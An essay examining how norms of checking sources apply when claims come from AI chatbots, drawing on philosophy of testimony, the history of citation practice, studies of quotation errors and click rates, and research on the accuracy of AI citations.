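# Checking sources when the source is an AI: how verification norms change and what this does to public discussion

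## What does it mean to check a source?

Checking a source means going back to where a claim came from to find out whether the source exists, whether it contains the claim, and whether it is credible. To some degree, scholars, journalists, lawyers and people arguing online all do this and expect it of one another. Many of the claims they now share come from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. An *AI answer* is a language model's reply to a user, whether the model wrote it from its training alone or from documents it had just retrieved.

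Suppose two people in a comment thread are arguing about a lower speed limit in their city, and one writes, "I asked ChatGPT and it says road deaths fell by a third." Who has to check the figure? The writer could have checked it before posting, and the opponent could check it before replying, as could a moderator or any other reader. Possibly nobody will, because half the thread considers the answer settled and the other half considers it worthless. Such posts are common enough to draw complaints. The programming essay *Appeal to aithority* (2025) describes people who post screenshots of a model ranking the language F# above C# to prove they are right. Its author has some sympathy for the ranking but calls the practice a dead end. Stop Citing AI's web page *But ChatGPT Said…* asks readers not to paste chatbot output to other people as if it were authoritative.

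Checking a source can involve three separate acts. Suppose the writer had instead cited a named report by the city's transport department. A reader can confirm that the report exists, usually with one search. The reader can also open it and confirm that it supports the claim. A citation *supports* a claim when the cited work exists and contains what the claim attributes to it. Finally, the reader can judge whether the report deserves trust by asking how the department counted deaths and whether it had a reason to flatter its own policy. A report can pass one of these checks and fail another. It may exist but not contain the figure, or it may contain the figure and still mislead because deaths fell by a third in the neighbouring cities too.

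When the source is "ChatGPT says", confirming that it exists and supports the claim does almost nothing to establish whether the claim is true. ChatGPT exists, and a screenshot would show that its answer contained the figure for road deaths, though asking again might not produce the same figure. As one user argued in *Proposed rule*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, answers to some questions vary with the asker's history, the wording of the prompt and chance. To judge whether the answer deserves trust, a reader has to look beyond it and find the city's accident figures.

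### Norms and habits

People often do things regularly without any norm requiring it. *Social Norms* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people would go on doing whatever their neighbours did. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they believe two things: that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation), and that enough others think they ought to follow it and may punish them if they don't (a normative expectation). How many is "enough" differs from person to person.

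The condition matters because following a norm usually takes effort. Suppose each of the two people in the thread can either check their own claims or skip checking. Each would most like to skip while the other checks, since that yields a reliable opponent for no work. Both checking is second best, both skipping is third, and checking alone is worst. In this game, a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by skipping no matter what the other does, so both skip and end up worse off than if both had checked. Bicchieri argues that a norm changes the ranking. For someone who accepts the norm and expects the other to comply, both checking becomes the best outcome, both skipping moves up to second, and skipping while the other checks drops to third. But both skipping remains stable too, so a group with the norm can settle into either pattern, depending on what its members expect of each other.

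Norms can disappear when people stop expecting others to follow them. The encyclopedia gives the example of a large group of thieves moving into a community with strict norms of honesty. Residents stop expecting honesty and then see no reason to be honest themselves, even if nobody has persuaded them that honesty was a mistake. A similar worry about AI is that people who come to expect everyone else to paste answers without checking them will lose their reason to check their own.

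A *verification norm* is a shared expectation, backed by approval or blame, that someone (the speaker, the audience or an appointed checker such as an editor) will check a claim's source. How often people check is not enough to show whether such a norm exists. The encyclopedia cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that nobody could expect them to share the catch. Hardly anyone shared, but the norm of sharing explained why they hunted alone. People also misjudge one another's standards. In another study the encyclopedia reports, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. People in the thread could likewise underestimate how many others privately support a verification norm.

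So "the norm has weakened" could mean that people check less, that they check as much as before but no longer blame those who don't, or that they have changed their minds about whose job checking is. On Bicchieri's account, a fall in checking damages the norm when others notice it and adjust their expectations. A rival account by Geoffrey Brennan and colleagues, described in the same encyclopedia entry, puts accountability at the centre. On this account, a norm exists when a significant share of a group holds the relevant attitude and a significant share knows this. A norm could then survive a good deal of neglect, provided that neglect still drew criticism. But asking "did you check that?" takes time and uses up goodwill, with no assurance that anyone else will join in.

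A change in the norm for who checks sources isn't necessarily a loss. If a newspaper's readers stop checking its claims because it has hired good fact-checkers, the checking may have improved. The same could be true of software that checks well.

*Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) gives three signs that a regularity has become a norm: people correct departures from it, they expect it of each other so that its absence calls for an explanation, and they write it into rules. Liapis and Panagopoulos were describing AI phrasing that becomes standard wording, but the signs also apply to checking sources. If someone in a thread reliably replies "source?" to a bare assertion, the thread has a verification norm of some strength, even if few people open the link that follows.

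### Passing on responsibility

Now the opponent does ask for a source, and the writer replies that the figure came from ChatGPT and any complaint should go there. This is *passing on responsibility*, which means answering a challenge to a claim by pointing to where one got it. Doing this is legitimate, because otherwise nobody could repeat a news story or a train time.

Philosophers who study testimony, or how people gain knowledge from what others say, have tried to work out what entitles someone to tell others something. *Testimonial Epistemic Rights in Online Spaces* (Boyd, 2022) gives the example of a baseball score. Ken tells a friend that the Blue Jays won last night, and the friend repeats it. If Ken was wrong, the friend may blame him for the false belief, and may send anyone who disputes the score back to him. Beliefs based on eyesight or memory come with no such rights, so a person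 who misreads a scoreboard has nobody to send a challenger to.

On Sanford Goldberg's account, as Boyd explains it, these rights arise because a listener relies on another rational being to have met certain responsibilities in forming and stating a belief. Relying on an instrument is different because an instrument has no such responsibilities. Benjamin McMyler, in a 2011 book, bases the rights mainly on the relationship between the two people. The speaker takes on responsibility for the claim, and the listener, by acknowledging this, gains a right to refer challenges back to the speaker.

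Hinchman's review of McMyler's *Testimony, Trust, and Authority* raises two objections. McMyler holds that an insincere speaker only pretends to take on responsibility, so the listener gains no right to send challenges back to the speaker. Hinchman finds this implausible because a liar owes an answer as much as anyone, even if none will come. His deeper objection is that a reason to believe something has to make it more likely to be true, and an unreliable speaker's willingness to take responsibility does not do that. Late in the book McMyler adds that the speaker must also be competent and reliable, but Hinchman replies that this condition then seems to provide all the evidential support. If he is right, passing on responsibility involves pointing to evidence and pointing to someone who can answer for it. These usually occur together, as they do with Ken, but they may not with a machine.

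Boyd argues that people on social media often accept a claim because many users have endorsed it, with little idea who first posted it, and that responsibility for the claim then spreads to the community that vetted it. When someone challenges the claim, the natural reply becomes "look it up on that site yourself". An AI answer fits this account poorly because it appears in one person's private window, where no other user has had a chance to vote on it or object.

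### Can an AI system be the end of the chain?

Much of the dispute depends on how a model produces its answers. In training, a program adjusts the model's many internal numbers until the model is good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. To answer a question, the model computes how likely each possible next word is given the text so far, the system picks one, and the process repeats. Without retrieval, the model has no documents to draw on as it writes. What it learned is spread across its internal numbers, with no reliable record of which text each part came from, so any reference in the answer is also predicted. With retrieval, the system first runs a search and copies passages from the results into the model's input. The model then predicts its answer from an input that includes those passages, and the system can attach links. *New sources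 of inaccuracy*, an article in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, credits retrieval with improving accuracy but notes that fabricated and inaccurate statements persist because the text is still predicted. Someone still has to read the linked page to find out whether it supports the sentence.

Chatbot answers do not always include links to sources. Plagiarism Today's *Why You Can't Fact-Check AI* (2026) describes a test in which the site asked six chatbots how the Enlightenment changed ideas about authorship. Only Copilot and Perplexity returned any citations.

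*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) makes the fullest case against letting the chain of sources stop at a machine. It borrows the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that asserting something is an action that commits the speaker to defending it with reasons. Brandom's example is a parrot trained to squawk "that is red" at red things. A listener who knows the parrot is reliable may infer that something red is nearby, as they would from a light meter, but the parrot has made no claim that it could defend. The paper argues that a machine asserts nothing either, because nobody can hold it responsible for its actions. On this view, a machine's output gives no reason for belief until a human vouches for it, and "the machine said so" is an excuse rather than a justification.

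Sparrow and Flenady argue that people cite thermometers without complaint because somebody vouched for the instrument long ago, and the need for vouching is no longer noticed. The obvious candidate to vouch for a chatbot is its developer. They doubt that this always works, since a developer may have little ability to verify what a model will write, and it can be unjust to hold people to claims they never made. They accept that a suitably placed person can vouch for a machine after watching it perform reliably over time, even without understanding its inner workings.

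That is a large concession, because it means a track record can provide much of the reason to trust a source, and chatbots have track records. One of their supporting points also looks weak. They suggest that ChatGPT may lack the concept "red" because it cannot stop when a light turns red, yet driverless cars, which they mention themselves, do stop at red lights. The argument therefore has to rest on responsibility alone.

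Other sceptical philosophers take a more moderate view. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that assertion requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker, which AI systems lack, but that they may still transmit knowledge in a different way. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) holds that a model inherits the products of human testimony without having the standing of someone who testifies.

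One reason to treat AI systems as sources in their own right is that people already do. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) observes that people engage with AI answers about facts as they would with an informant's word rather than a thermometer reading. This practice could be a mistake. Boyd also notes that some theories do not in principle exclude an instrument that testifies, because they base a listener's rights on the rules that govern asserting, whoever does it. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, suggests that the trouble lies partly in the vocabulary, which philosophers built around human beings and which fits machines poorly even where people rely on them much as they rely on experts.

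An AI system differs from a thermometer in that a user can argue with it. Earp (2026) describes doing this in *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*. He had read in the *New York Times* that the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had won the prize, and he asked ChatGPT why. ChatGPT replied that she had not won it and that he was probably thinking of the European Parliament's Sakharov Prize. When he pasted in the newspaper's sentence, ChatGPT called it factually wrong and recommended a correction. Earp notes that the recency of the award was essential to the story, since a model has information about events after its training only if someone or something supplies the text. In this case, ChatGPT rejected the text that Earp supplied.

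*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would explain this by saying that such a system has no place inside it where a claim can be tested, withdrawn or defended. That is too strong a description of what users see, since chatbots often withdraw a claim under pressure. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a narrower complaint that avoids this objection. When a person asserts something in public, others can track how often that person is right, ask what the claim is based on, and trace it to its source. If Carol and Bob both call Alice dishonest, it matters a great deal whether they each got it from Eve. Readers can trace a pasted AI answer only to the person who pasted it. The essay adds that even if models were minds, their text would not be the poster's own testimony.

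The two sides are partly answering different questions. An AI answer can be evidence that road deaths fell, and good evidence if the system is usually right about such things. But it cannot take over the writer's duty to answer for the figure. If a reader questions the figure and the writer refers them to ChatGPT, but nobody at OpenAI vouched for it, then either the writer must still answer for it or nobody does.

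### Declared and undeclared AI answers

How much the opponent can do about this depends on what the writer discloses. A claim has *AI provenance* if it came from an AI system, whether or not the person repeating it says so.

A commenter who writes "I asked ChatGPT" tells readers what kind of source they are dealing with, so they can discount it as they see fit, but gives them no document to open. The sentence both discloses the use of AI and cites the AI as a source, two functions that academic publishing tries to keep separate. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Case for Not Citing Chatbots as Information Sources Part II* (2024) argues that authors should disclose how they used AI, as they would a conflict of interest, but should not cite a chatbot as the source of a fact. In a comment thread, it is hard to thank someone for the disclosure while objecting to the citation when both are in the same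 short sentence.

An opponent can check more when the writer says that an answer came from an AI and pastes it with links to the pages the system retrieved. Anyone can then confirm that the pages exist and see whether they support the figure. The links may also lead to a source that readers can contact, such as a transport department with a telephone number. This form comes closest to an ordinary citation, provided that somebody follows the links.

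A writer who doesn't declare that a claim came from an AI just states that road deaths fell by a third. Liapis and Panagopoulos call a version of this "provenance laundering". Once people adopt a model's wording as their own, listeners judge it with the caution appropriate to the speaker, and sometimes even the speaker has forgotten where it came from. They cite estimates that language models had processed at least 13.5 percent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and that by late that year about 14 percent of the text of United Nations press releases was AI-assisted. Researchers inferred these shares from patterns in the wording, so the figures don't show whether writers concealed their use of AI, or whether the AI supplied facts or only polished sentences.

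A writer who doesn't disclose using an AI nominally takes full responsibility for the claim, because it now stands in the writer's own name, but readers may not be able to hold the writer to it. *We Need to Talk About Botsplaining* (2025) describes social media users who ask a chatbot to rebut another person's post and paste the result as a reply, mostly without saying so, though its author thinks the style gives them away. When asked to stop, they often give that request to the chatbot too and paste its answer.

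## How were sources checked before AI, and how well?

Long before chatbots existed, writers cited books they had not read. In the prologue to *Don Quixote*, published in 1605, a friend advises Cervantes to find a book with a long alphabetical list of authorities and copy the list into his own. The friend says this will make the book look learned, and nobody will bother to check whether he followed those authors. *Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011), a study of how scientists copy references from one another, opens with this passage. For the joke to work, readers had to think that authors ought to know the books they list and suspect that many don't.

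### How checking came to be expected

One of the earliest systematic ways of checking sources developed for hadith, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. Each hadith has a text and an *isnad*, a list of the people who passed it on. According to a saying attributed to Ibn Sirin, a scholar in Basra who died around 729, people began asking who had transmitted a report only after a civil war. By the ninth century specialist critics were examining these lists, using methods that Jonathan Brown describes in his 2009 book *Hadith*. They asked whether each transmitter could have met the next and whether he was honest. They tested his accuracy by comparing his version with what other students had reported from the same teacher. They recorded their verdicts in biographical dictionaries, which graded thousands of transmitters from reliable to liar. A man with a bad grade lost his standing,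 and later scholars discounted reports that depended on him.

Historians disagree about how well this worked. Joseph Schacht argued in 1950 that jurists had extended many chains by attaching older and more respected names to the opinions of their own time, so that the most impressive chains were often the latest. Harald Motzki and others have since defended earlier dates for some of the material. Either way, a forger who knew what the critics looked for could try to supply it.

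The Royal Society of London, founded in 1660, took the motto *Nullius in verba*, roughly "take nobody's word for it". Its members could not follow this in practice. Air pumps, for example, were expensive and unreliable, so most people learned the results of air-pump experiments from those who had watched them. In *A Social History of Truth* (1994), Steven Shapin argues that members decided whom to believe largely by social rank. A gentleman's independent income supposedly left him no reason to lie, he had honour to lose, and anyone who called him a liar risked a duel. Robert Boyle performed experiments before witnesses of good standing and named some of them in print, but he rarely named the paid assistants who worked the apparatus. In *A Culture of Fact* (2000), Barbara Shapiro instead traces the rules for judging testimony to English law courts, where jurors also weighed a witness's skill,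 opportunity to observe and agreement with other witnesses. In both accounts, people mostly assessed the witness because they could not repeat the experiment.

Footnotes let readers examine an author's sources as well as the author's character. Anthony Grafton's *The Footnote* (1997) shows that the practice is older than Leopold von Ranke, the nineteenth-century German historian who often gets the credit. Pierre Bayle first planned his *Historical and Critical Dictionary* of 1697 as a catalogue of other writers' mistakes, and filled it with notes that quoted and disputed his sources. In 1778 Henry Davis, a young Oxford graduate, went through Edward Gibbon's notes to *The Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* and accused him of misquotation and plagiarism. Gibbon published a reply the next year, in which he invited Davis to call at his house on any afternoon when Gibbon was out, so that a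 servant could show him the library.

Grafton doubts that footnotes prove much by themselves, since no reader can follow all of them and a dishonest writer can use them too. They do show an opponent where to start checking. According to *Chapter and Verse*, a history of scholarly citation, reviewers and readers now expect full references so that they can consult the sources if they wish. Authors are responsible for getting their references right, though journals sometimes check them for accuracy and completeness before publication. Consulting a source can still take a day's travel. In *History's Footnote Problem*, Douma (2023) recounts a trip to the US national archives in Maryland to check two footnotes.

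Failing such a check can end a career. Michael Bellesiles argued in *Arming America* (2000) that few early Americans owned guns, and the book won the Bancroft Prize, a leading award for American history. Clayton Cramer, a software engineer who wrote about the history of guns, compared the book's notes with their sources and found discrepancies. Academics then found more. Bellesiles had cited San Francisco probate records that local officials said were destroyed in the 1906 earthquake and fire. He resigned from Emory University in 2002, and Columbia University withdrew the prize.

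American magazines made checking the publisher's job. *Time*, founded in 1923, employed researchers, nearly all of them women, to verify what its mostly male writers had written. *The New Yorker* set up its checking department after a 1927 profile of the poet Edna St. Vincent Millay contained so many errors that her mother complained. A checker marks every statement that could be wrong, asks the writer for notes and documents, and calls the people described. The magazine has a reason to pay for this, since a mistake can lead to an embarrassing correction or a libel suit. Its readers see no references and rely on the department. Newspapers had less time for such work and book publishers had less money for it, and both mostly left it to authors and editors.

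A checker who relies on the writer's notes can be fooled by forged ones. Stephen Glass, who worked as a fact-checker at *The New Republic* before writing for it, forged notes and a company website to get invented stories past his colleagues. In 1998 Adam Penenberg, a reporter for the online arm of *Forbes*, tried to find the company in one of the stories and could not. *The New Republic* fired Glass and concluded that he had fabricated material in 27 of 41 articles.

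Wikipedia, which started in 2001, has no checking department, and most of its editors use pseudonyms. Under its verifiability policy, readers must be able to trace a statement to a reliable published source. An editor who adds a statement has to supply the source if anyone challenges it, and any other editor may tag the statement "citation needed" or delete it. Editors who repeatedly break the policy risk being blocked, but usually the only penalty is deletion. The policy has no effect on statements that nobody checks. In 2005 an invented biography that linked the journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations stayed up for about four months. Even a proper citation can mislead if the newspaper cited took its facts from Wikipedia.

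### How often citations are wrong

A *quotation error* is a citation of a real work that does not say what the citing author attributes to it. The term covers paraphrases as well as direct quotations. Researchers measure the error rate by comparing a sample of citations from published articles with the works cited. Medicine has the most such studies. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 of them, covering 7,321 references, and estimated that 25.4 percent of references were wrong or problematic.

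About half of those errors were major, meaning that the source did not support the claim at all. In a 1985 study, Gerald De Lacey and colleagues found the statement that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome cited to sources that did not mention the syndrome. Minor errors do not undermine the main claim. For example, De Lacey's team found an article that referred to 42 patients when its source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many studies also count secondary quotations, in which an author cites a review article for a finding that the review took from elsewhere. Readers can find the claim in the review, but must follow another reference to find the evidence.

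The error rate depends heavily on whether researchers divide by references or by quotations. Suppose an article has ten references, cites them sixteen times in all, and gets two of those citations wrong. The error rate is 20 percent of references but 12.5 percent of quotations. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) covers 46 studies and 32,074 quotations and gives a rate of 16.9 percent. The 2015 review it updates gave 25.4 percent, but almost all of the difference comes from how quotations were counted. In the update, 22 of the studies had reported only how many references they examined, so Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations using an average of 1.56 per reference from studies that had counted both. When they treated the 28 studies from the 2015 review the same way, the earlier rate fell to 17.0 percent.

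So the fall came from how the rate was calculated. Baethge and Jergas also found no trend across articles published between 1984 and 2022. Editors and researchers had complained about misquotation for four decades and recommended the same remedies, such as spot checks by journals, without any visible effect on the rate. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and Baethge and Jergas suggest that their estimate may be among the last to be largely unaffected by AI.

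The newer figure is probably too low, because estimating extra quotations enlarges the denominator without adding any errors those quotations might contain. The studies that needed this adjustment had an average error rate of 12.7 percent, against 21.5 percent for the others. Individual results also vary widely, and by the review's calculation a new study could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5 to 46 percent. Some of the variation comes from judgement. Two people rating the same citations usually agree fairly well, but agreement on minor errors was poor in the one study in the 2015 review that reported it separately.

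How an error is defined matters just as much outside medicine. Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, examined 250 citations from journals such as *Science* and *Nature* and found an error rate of 25 percent. Times Higher Education reported that about half of the errors were citations that no outside source could have substantiated. In a typical case, an article described its methods in a single sentence that cited another paper and said the methods were the same. The cited paper cannot confirm what later researchers did in their own laboratory, but many readers would see nothing wrong with the citation. Douma discusses a study that found a similar rate in history journals, about a quarter. He considers that high but not improbable, and points out that historians write down wrong dates and mix up notes when they revise a paragraph.

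For *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025) sent researchers a real passage that cited their work and asked whether the citation was appropriate. Of the 2,648 who replied, 16.6 percent disagreed that it was. While 62.4 percent thought that their article fully supported the statement, 29.5 percent thought it gave partial support. Among those who felt that the citation oversimplified their work, 43.7 percent still called it appropriate. About 2 percent of the nearly 128,000 people surveyed responded, and authors with a grievance may have been keener to reply. Even so, the result is very close to the 2025 estimate for medicine, which was based on a different method.

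Some cases are much worse than these averages. Wakeling and colleagues describe a study by Andreas Stang and others of citations to a commentary that criticised a scale for judging the quality of medical studies. 98 percent of the indirect quotations presented the commentary as supporting the use of the scale. Stang's team concluded that the vast majority of those who cited the commentary had not read it.

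An author can make a quotation error after reading the source, because people misread and misremember, and can also copy a correct citation from another paper's reference list without opening the source. Estimating how many authors read what they cite therefore takes a different kind of evidence.

### Copied misprints

In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury found evidence of copied citations in misprints. They studied citations of a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, which other papers had cited about 4,300 times by late 2002. The volume, page or year was wrong in 196 of those citations, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one of them appeared 78 times. Authors who repeat the same wrong page number have almost certainly copied it from somebody else's reference list.

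Each of the 45 misprints started with one author. The other 151 authors repeated an existing misprint, so they copied. If we give the first 45 the benefit of the doubt and assume they consulted the original, the simplest estimate is that 45 of the 196 authors, or 23 percent, did so.

That estimate assumes that people make no new typing errors when they copy a reference, but they can. *Theory of citing* reaches the same figure without that assumption. On average, other authors copied each misprint 151/45, or about 3.4, times. Someone copying a reference cannot tell a wrong one from a right one, so authors should copy correct references just as often. For every reference taken from the original there are therefore about 3.4 copies, and the share taken from the original is 1/(1 + 3.4), again about 23 percent. Allowing for new errors made during copying lowers this to 22 percent. Allowing for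 the longer time that early citations have had to spread lowers it to 17 percent. Across twelve well-known papers, the method that gave 22 percent produced results from 11 to 58 percent, and a single rate of about 20 percent fitted all twelve.

The first paper underestimated the chance that different authors would make the same mistake independently. It put the chance of repeating a misprint by accident at one in ten thousand, using the example of a four-digit page number with one wrong digit, but there are only 36 ways to get one digit of such a number wrong. The later version gives a more careful estimate, allowing for about fifty likely misprints in a typical reference. If each were equally likely, the most common one should appear about four times among the 196 misprints, but it appeared 78 times.

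Simkin and Roychowdhury also tested two other objections to their data, and neither changes the overall result much. Some authors had repeated their own earlier misprint, or a co-author's, and correcting for this raised the simplest estimate from 23 to 29 percent. Other misprints were errors in the citation database. When the researchers looked up 88 supposedly misprinted citations in the original articles, 16 were correct.

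The inference that people who copied a reference hadn't read the paper is much weaker. *Sloppy Science*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, calls it a fallacy. Its author has often read a paper one day and looked up the bibliographic details elsewhere on another. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that, before the internet, copying a reference took about as much effort as typing it from the paper, and that anyone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the misprint. The second argument is reasonable for people who discovered the paper through a reference list, but it doesn't cover a physicist who already had a photocopy. Their definition of a "reader" also counts some people who hadn't read the paper, because it includes anyone who took the reference from a trusted database as well as anyone who took it from the paper itself.

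Another difficulty is that only famous papers have enough misprints to analyse, and these may be the papers that authors are least likely to read. *Why (almost) Everything We Know About Citations is Wrong* reports preliminary findings from a survey of thousands of authors, who knew the content of their references less well when the references were famous. Simkin and Roychowdhury raise their average for one physics journal to about a third because an author is more likely to have come across a little-cited paper directly. The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI, 2003) mentioned in its newsletter a physicist who studied citations and thought that half of citing authors had read the original.

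Sometimes authors copied the content too. *Theory of citing* describes how Cole and Cole introduced three distortions when they quoted a passage from a book by Ortega. Hoerman and Nowicke later found seven papers that cited Cole and Cole and also quoted the passage. Six of them repeated all three distortions. A copied page number cannot explain this, because the authors reproduced altered text that they would have corrected if they had compared it with the book.

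Whether citing an unread paper breaks a norm depends partly on the field. Knobe (2025), in *How People Cite Old Papers in Philosophy vs. Psychology*, observes that philosophers are supposed to read decades-old papers carefully and explain accurately what they argued. He writes that psychologists make less effort and quite commonly cite an old paper without reading it. Reading is also a matter of degree. The questionnaire in *Status drives how we cite (2020)* asked authors how well they knew a paper they had cited, with answers ranging from as well as their own work to only the main findings. For many citations, knowing the main findings is probably enough.

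### Links that few people open

Readers have less reason to check references than authors, whose names are on the work. In *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020) logged what readers of the English edition did with references over four weeks in March and April 2019. Readers opened at least one reference in 0.29 percent of views of pages that had linked references. The rate was 0.56 percent on desktop computers and 0.13 percent on mobile devices. Of the 24 million different web addresses cited, 93 percent received no clicks in those four weeks.

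Readers can also hold the mouse over a footnote number to see the source's details without leaving the page, which they did in about 1.4 percent of desktop page views. Those details may show whether a statement rests on a newspaper or a personal website, but not whether the source supports it.

Even 0.29 percent probably overstates how often readers were checking, because some may have opened references for other reasons. Piccardi and colleagues found that references about births, deaths and marriages were particularly popular, and someone who clicks on an obituary may just want to read it. They also found that readers clicked more on short pages than on long ones (0.68 against 0.27 percent), and more on low-quality articles. Piccardi and West (2025), in *Navigating Knowledge*, suggest that readers go to the sources for more information when an article leaves them unsatisfied. Low quality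 could also make readers suspicious, though, and a log of clicks doesn't show why they clicked.

The study leaves out the people most likely to check sources. To observe ordinary readers, Piccardi and colleagues discarded the activity of everyone who was logged in or had edited a page during the period, which excludes the people who add sources, challenge them and remove statements without them. On a site of this size, even a low rate produces many clicks. Piccardi and West put the number of clicks on links in reference sections at more than 14 million in a month. These clicks are spread very unevenly across articles. About 83 percent of the articles that anyone opened had fewer than 300 views in the month, and at the average rate an article with 300 views would have less than one visit in which a reader opened a reference.

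*Social Clicks*, a 2016 paper by Maksym Gabielkov, Arthi Ramachandran and colleagues, examined a month of Twitter links to five large news organisations and found that 59 percent of the links received no clicks from Twitter. News reports turned this into the claim that six in ten people share articles without reading them. The study had not measured whether people read the articles they shared. Someone could have read an article on the newspaper's own site, then posted a link that none of their followers clicked. The news reports had made a quotation error, which spread widely as people shared them.

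Better evidence came in 2024 from *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, by S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues. They analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links, from 2017 to 2020, a period that ended two years before ChatGPT's release. They estimated that about 75 percent of shares came from users who had not clicked on the link first. Partisan users shared without clicking more often, especially when political content matched their own views. Some users may have read the story elsewhere, and the researchers could not follow individuals because Facebook supplied the data in aggregate. Still, unlike the Twitter figure, the estimate measures whether the person sharing had clicked.

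In 2020 Twitter began asking users who were about to repost an unopened article whether they wanted to read it first. The company reported that people opened articles 40 percent more often after seeing the question, though opening an article is much less than checking its sources. Many of them evidently had time to read the article but had not thought of it, or had not expected anyone to care.

### A few checkers and the threat of exposure

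Footnotes and citations could influence writers even if only a small minority of readers ever checked them. Suppose each note in a history book has a 1 percent chance of being compared with its source. A historian who invents one note will almost certainly get away with it, but one who invents fifty faces about a 40 percent chance that somebody will check at least one of them, if the checks are independent. In practice the risk is higher, because a person who finds one false note will look at the others, as Cramer did with *Arming America*. Because being caught could end a historian's career, this risk is a serious deterrent.

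The same arithmetic may explain why misquotation persisted. Someone who cites a paper from its abstract runs a small risk each time, and the penalty is slight. Wakeling and colleagues asked authors what they did when they found an inappropriate citation of their own work. Only 11.3 percent had ever taken action, while 46.4 percent had found at least one and done nothing, so only about a fifth of those who had found one had ever responded. Most of these wrote to the citing authors, and hardly anyone contacted the publisher. Early-career researchers were less likely to act than their seniors (4.5 against 12.6 percent). Some respondents thought it was not worth the effort, and authors also have little incentive to complain about a citation that adds to their citation count.

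Scholarly publishing therefore seems to have had a strong norm against making up sources and a weaker one against misdescribing them. Before language models began supplying invented references, a made-up source was usually deliberate and exposure was humiliating, while a misdescribed source could always be an honest mistake. Magazines guarded against both by paying people to check. Wikipedia relied on volunteers, who checked only some articles closely. In each case, the norm depended on a few people checking sources and on writers thinking they might.

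This makes it hard to detect a decline in checking by counting clicks. If hardly any users open the links beneath an AI answer, they may be behaving as Wikipedia's readers did in 2019. A sixth of citations failing to support their claims would not be new either, since medical journals have had that failure rate since the 1980s. To show that the protection has weakened, one would need evidence that people in comparable situations used to check more, that the few checkers have stopped, or that the consequences of being exposed are now milder. The protection can also weaken when people check as much as before. If writers produce twice as many sourced claims and the same few people check at the same pace, the chance that any one false claim is caught falls by half.

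## What makes an AI answer hard to check?

People can check fewer claims when each one takes longer. Henry Davis could compare Gibbon's notes with the books they named, and Gibbon could answer him. An AI answer often gives a reader fewer ways to check it.

An AI answer is hard to check partly because it has no author to question. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April to summarise a paper he had written with Kirsten Jack. The summary included the claim that poetry improves memory by 27 percent. The paper examined poems from workshops in Manchester and Bristol, did not look at memory and contained no such figure. If a journalist had printed the 27 percent, a reader could have asked her where she got it, and she could have checked her notes. A model working from its training alone has no record of where a figure came from, so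 if a user asks, it predicts that answer too.

Asking the question again may not help, because the answer can change. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The models were reliable on many questions, but in a handful of cases they clearly gave inconsistent answers, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer altogether. The Open Data Institute (ODI) also found high levels of inconsistency when it tested models on questions about British public services. So if a reader of the speed-limit thread asks ChatGPT and gets a different figure from the one in the post, that doesn't show that the poster misquoted the answer.

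The reader also cannot see the rest of the poster's conversation, which affects what the system looks up. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and the search logs. About 80 percent of the words in a system's first search queries could have come from the conversation history, and 30 percent from the latest prompt, so some appeared in both. If the poster had complained about cyclists earlier in the conversation, for example, the system might have searched for pages about cyclists. Trying a different chatbot also brings up different pages. Reddit and YouTube dominated the search results on ChatGPT and Grok but never appeared in Claude's.

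A reader cannot tell which sentences in an AI answer came from a retrieved page and which the model supplied from its training. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and used a language model to compare each claim with the pages the system had retrieved. Human annotators agreed with 93 percent of the model's judgements. The citation directly after a claim supported it in only 30 to 46 percent of cases. Other claims were supported by a link elsewhere in the answer. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14 and 53 percent of claims were supported only by pages that the system had retrieved but never cited. At least 15 to 20 percent had no support in any of the pages. Claims supported only by uncited pages look the same on the screen as unsupported ones, but on ChatGPT they scored 3.33 out of 5 for factual accuracy, against 2.84 for unsupported claims and 3.47 for claims with a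 supporting citation beside them.

"Deep research" products, which search for some time and then write a long report, add further steps between a source and the sentence based on it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines systems in which one model plans the work, others search and write short notes, and another turns the notes into a report. The model that writes the report may also take material from the plan, which usually has no citations.

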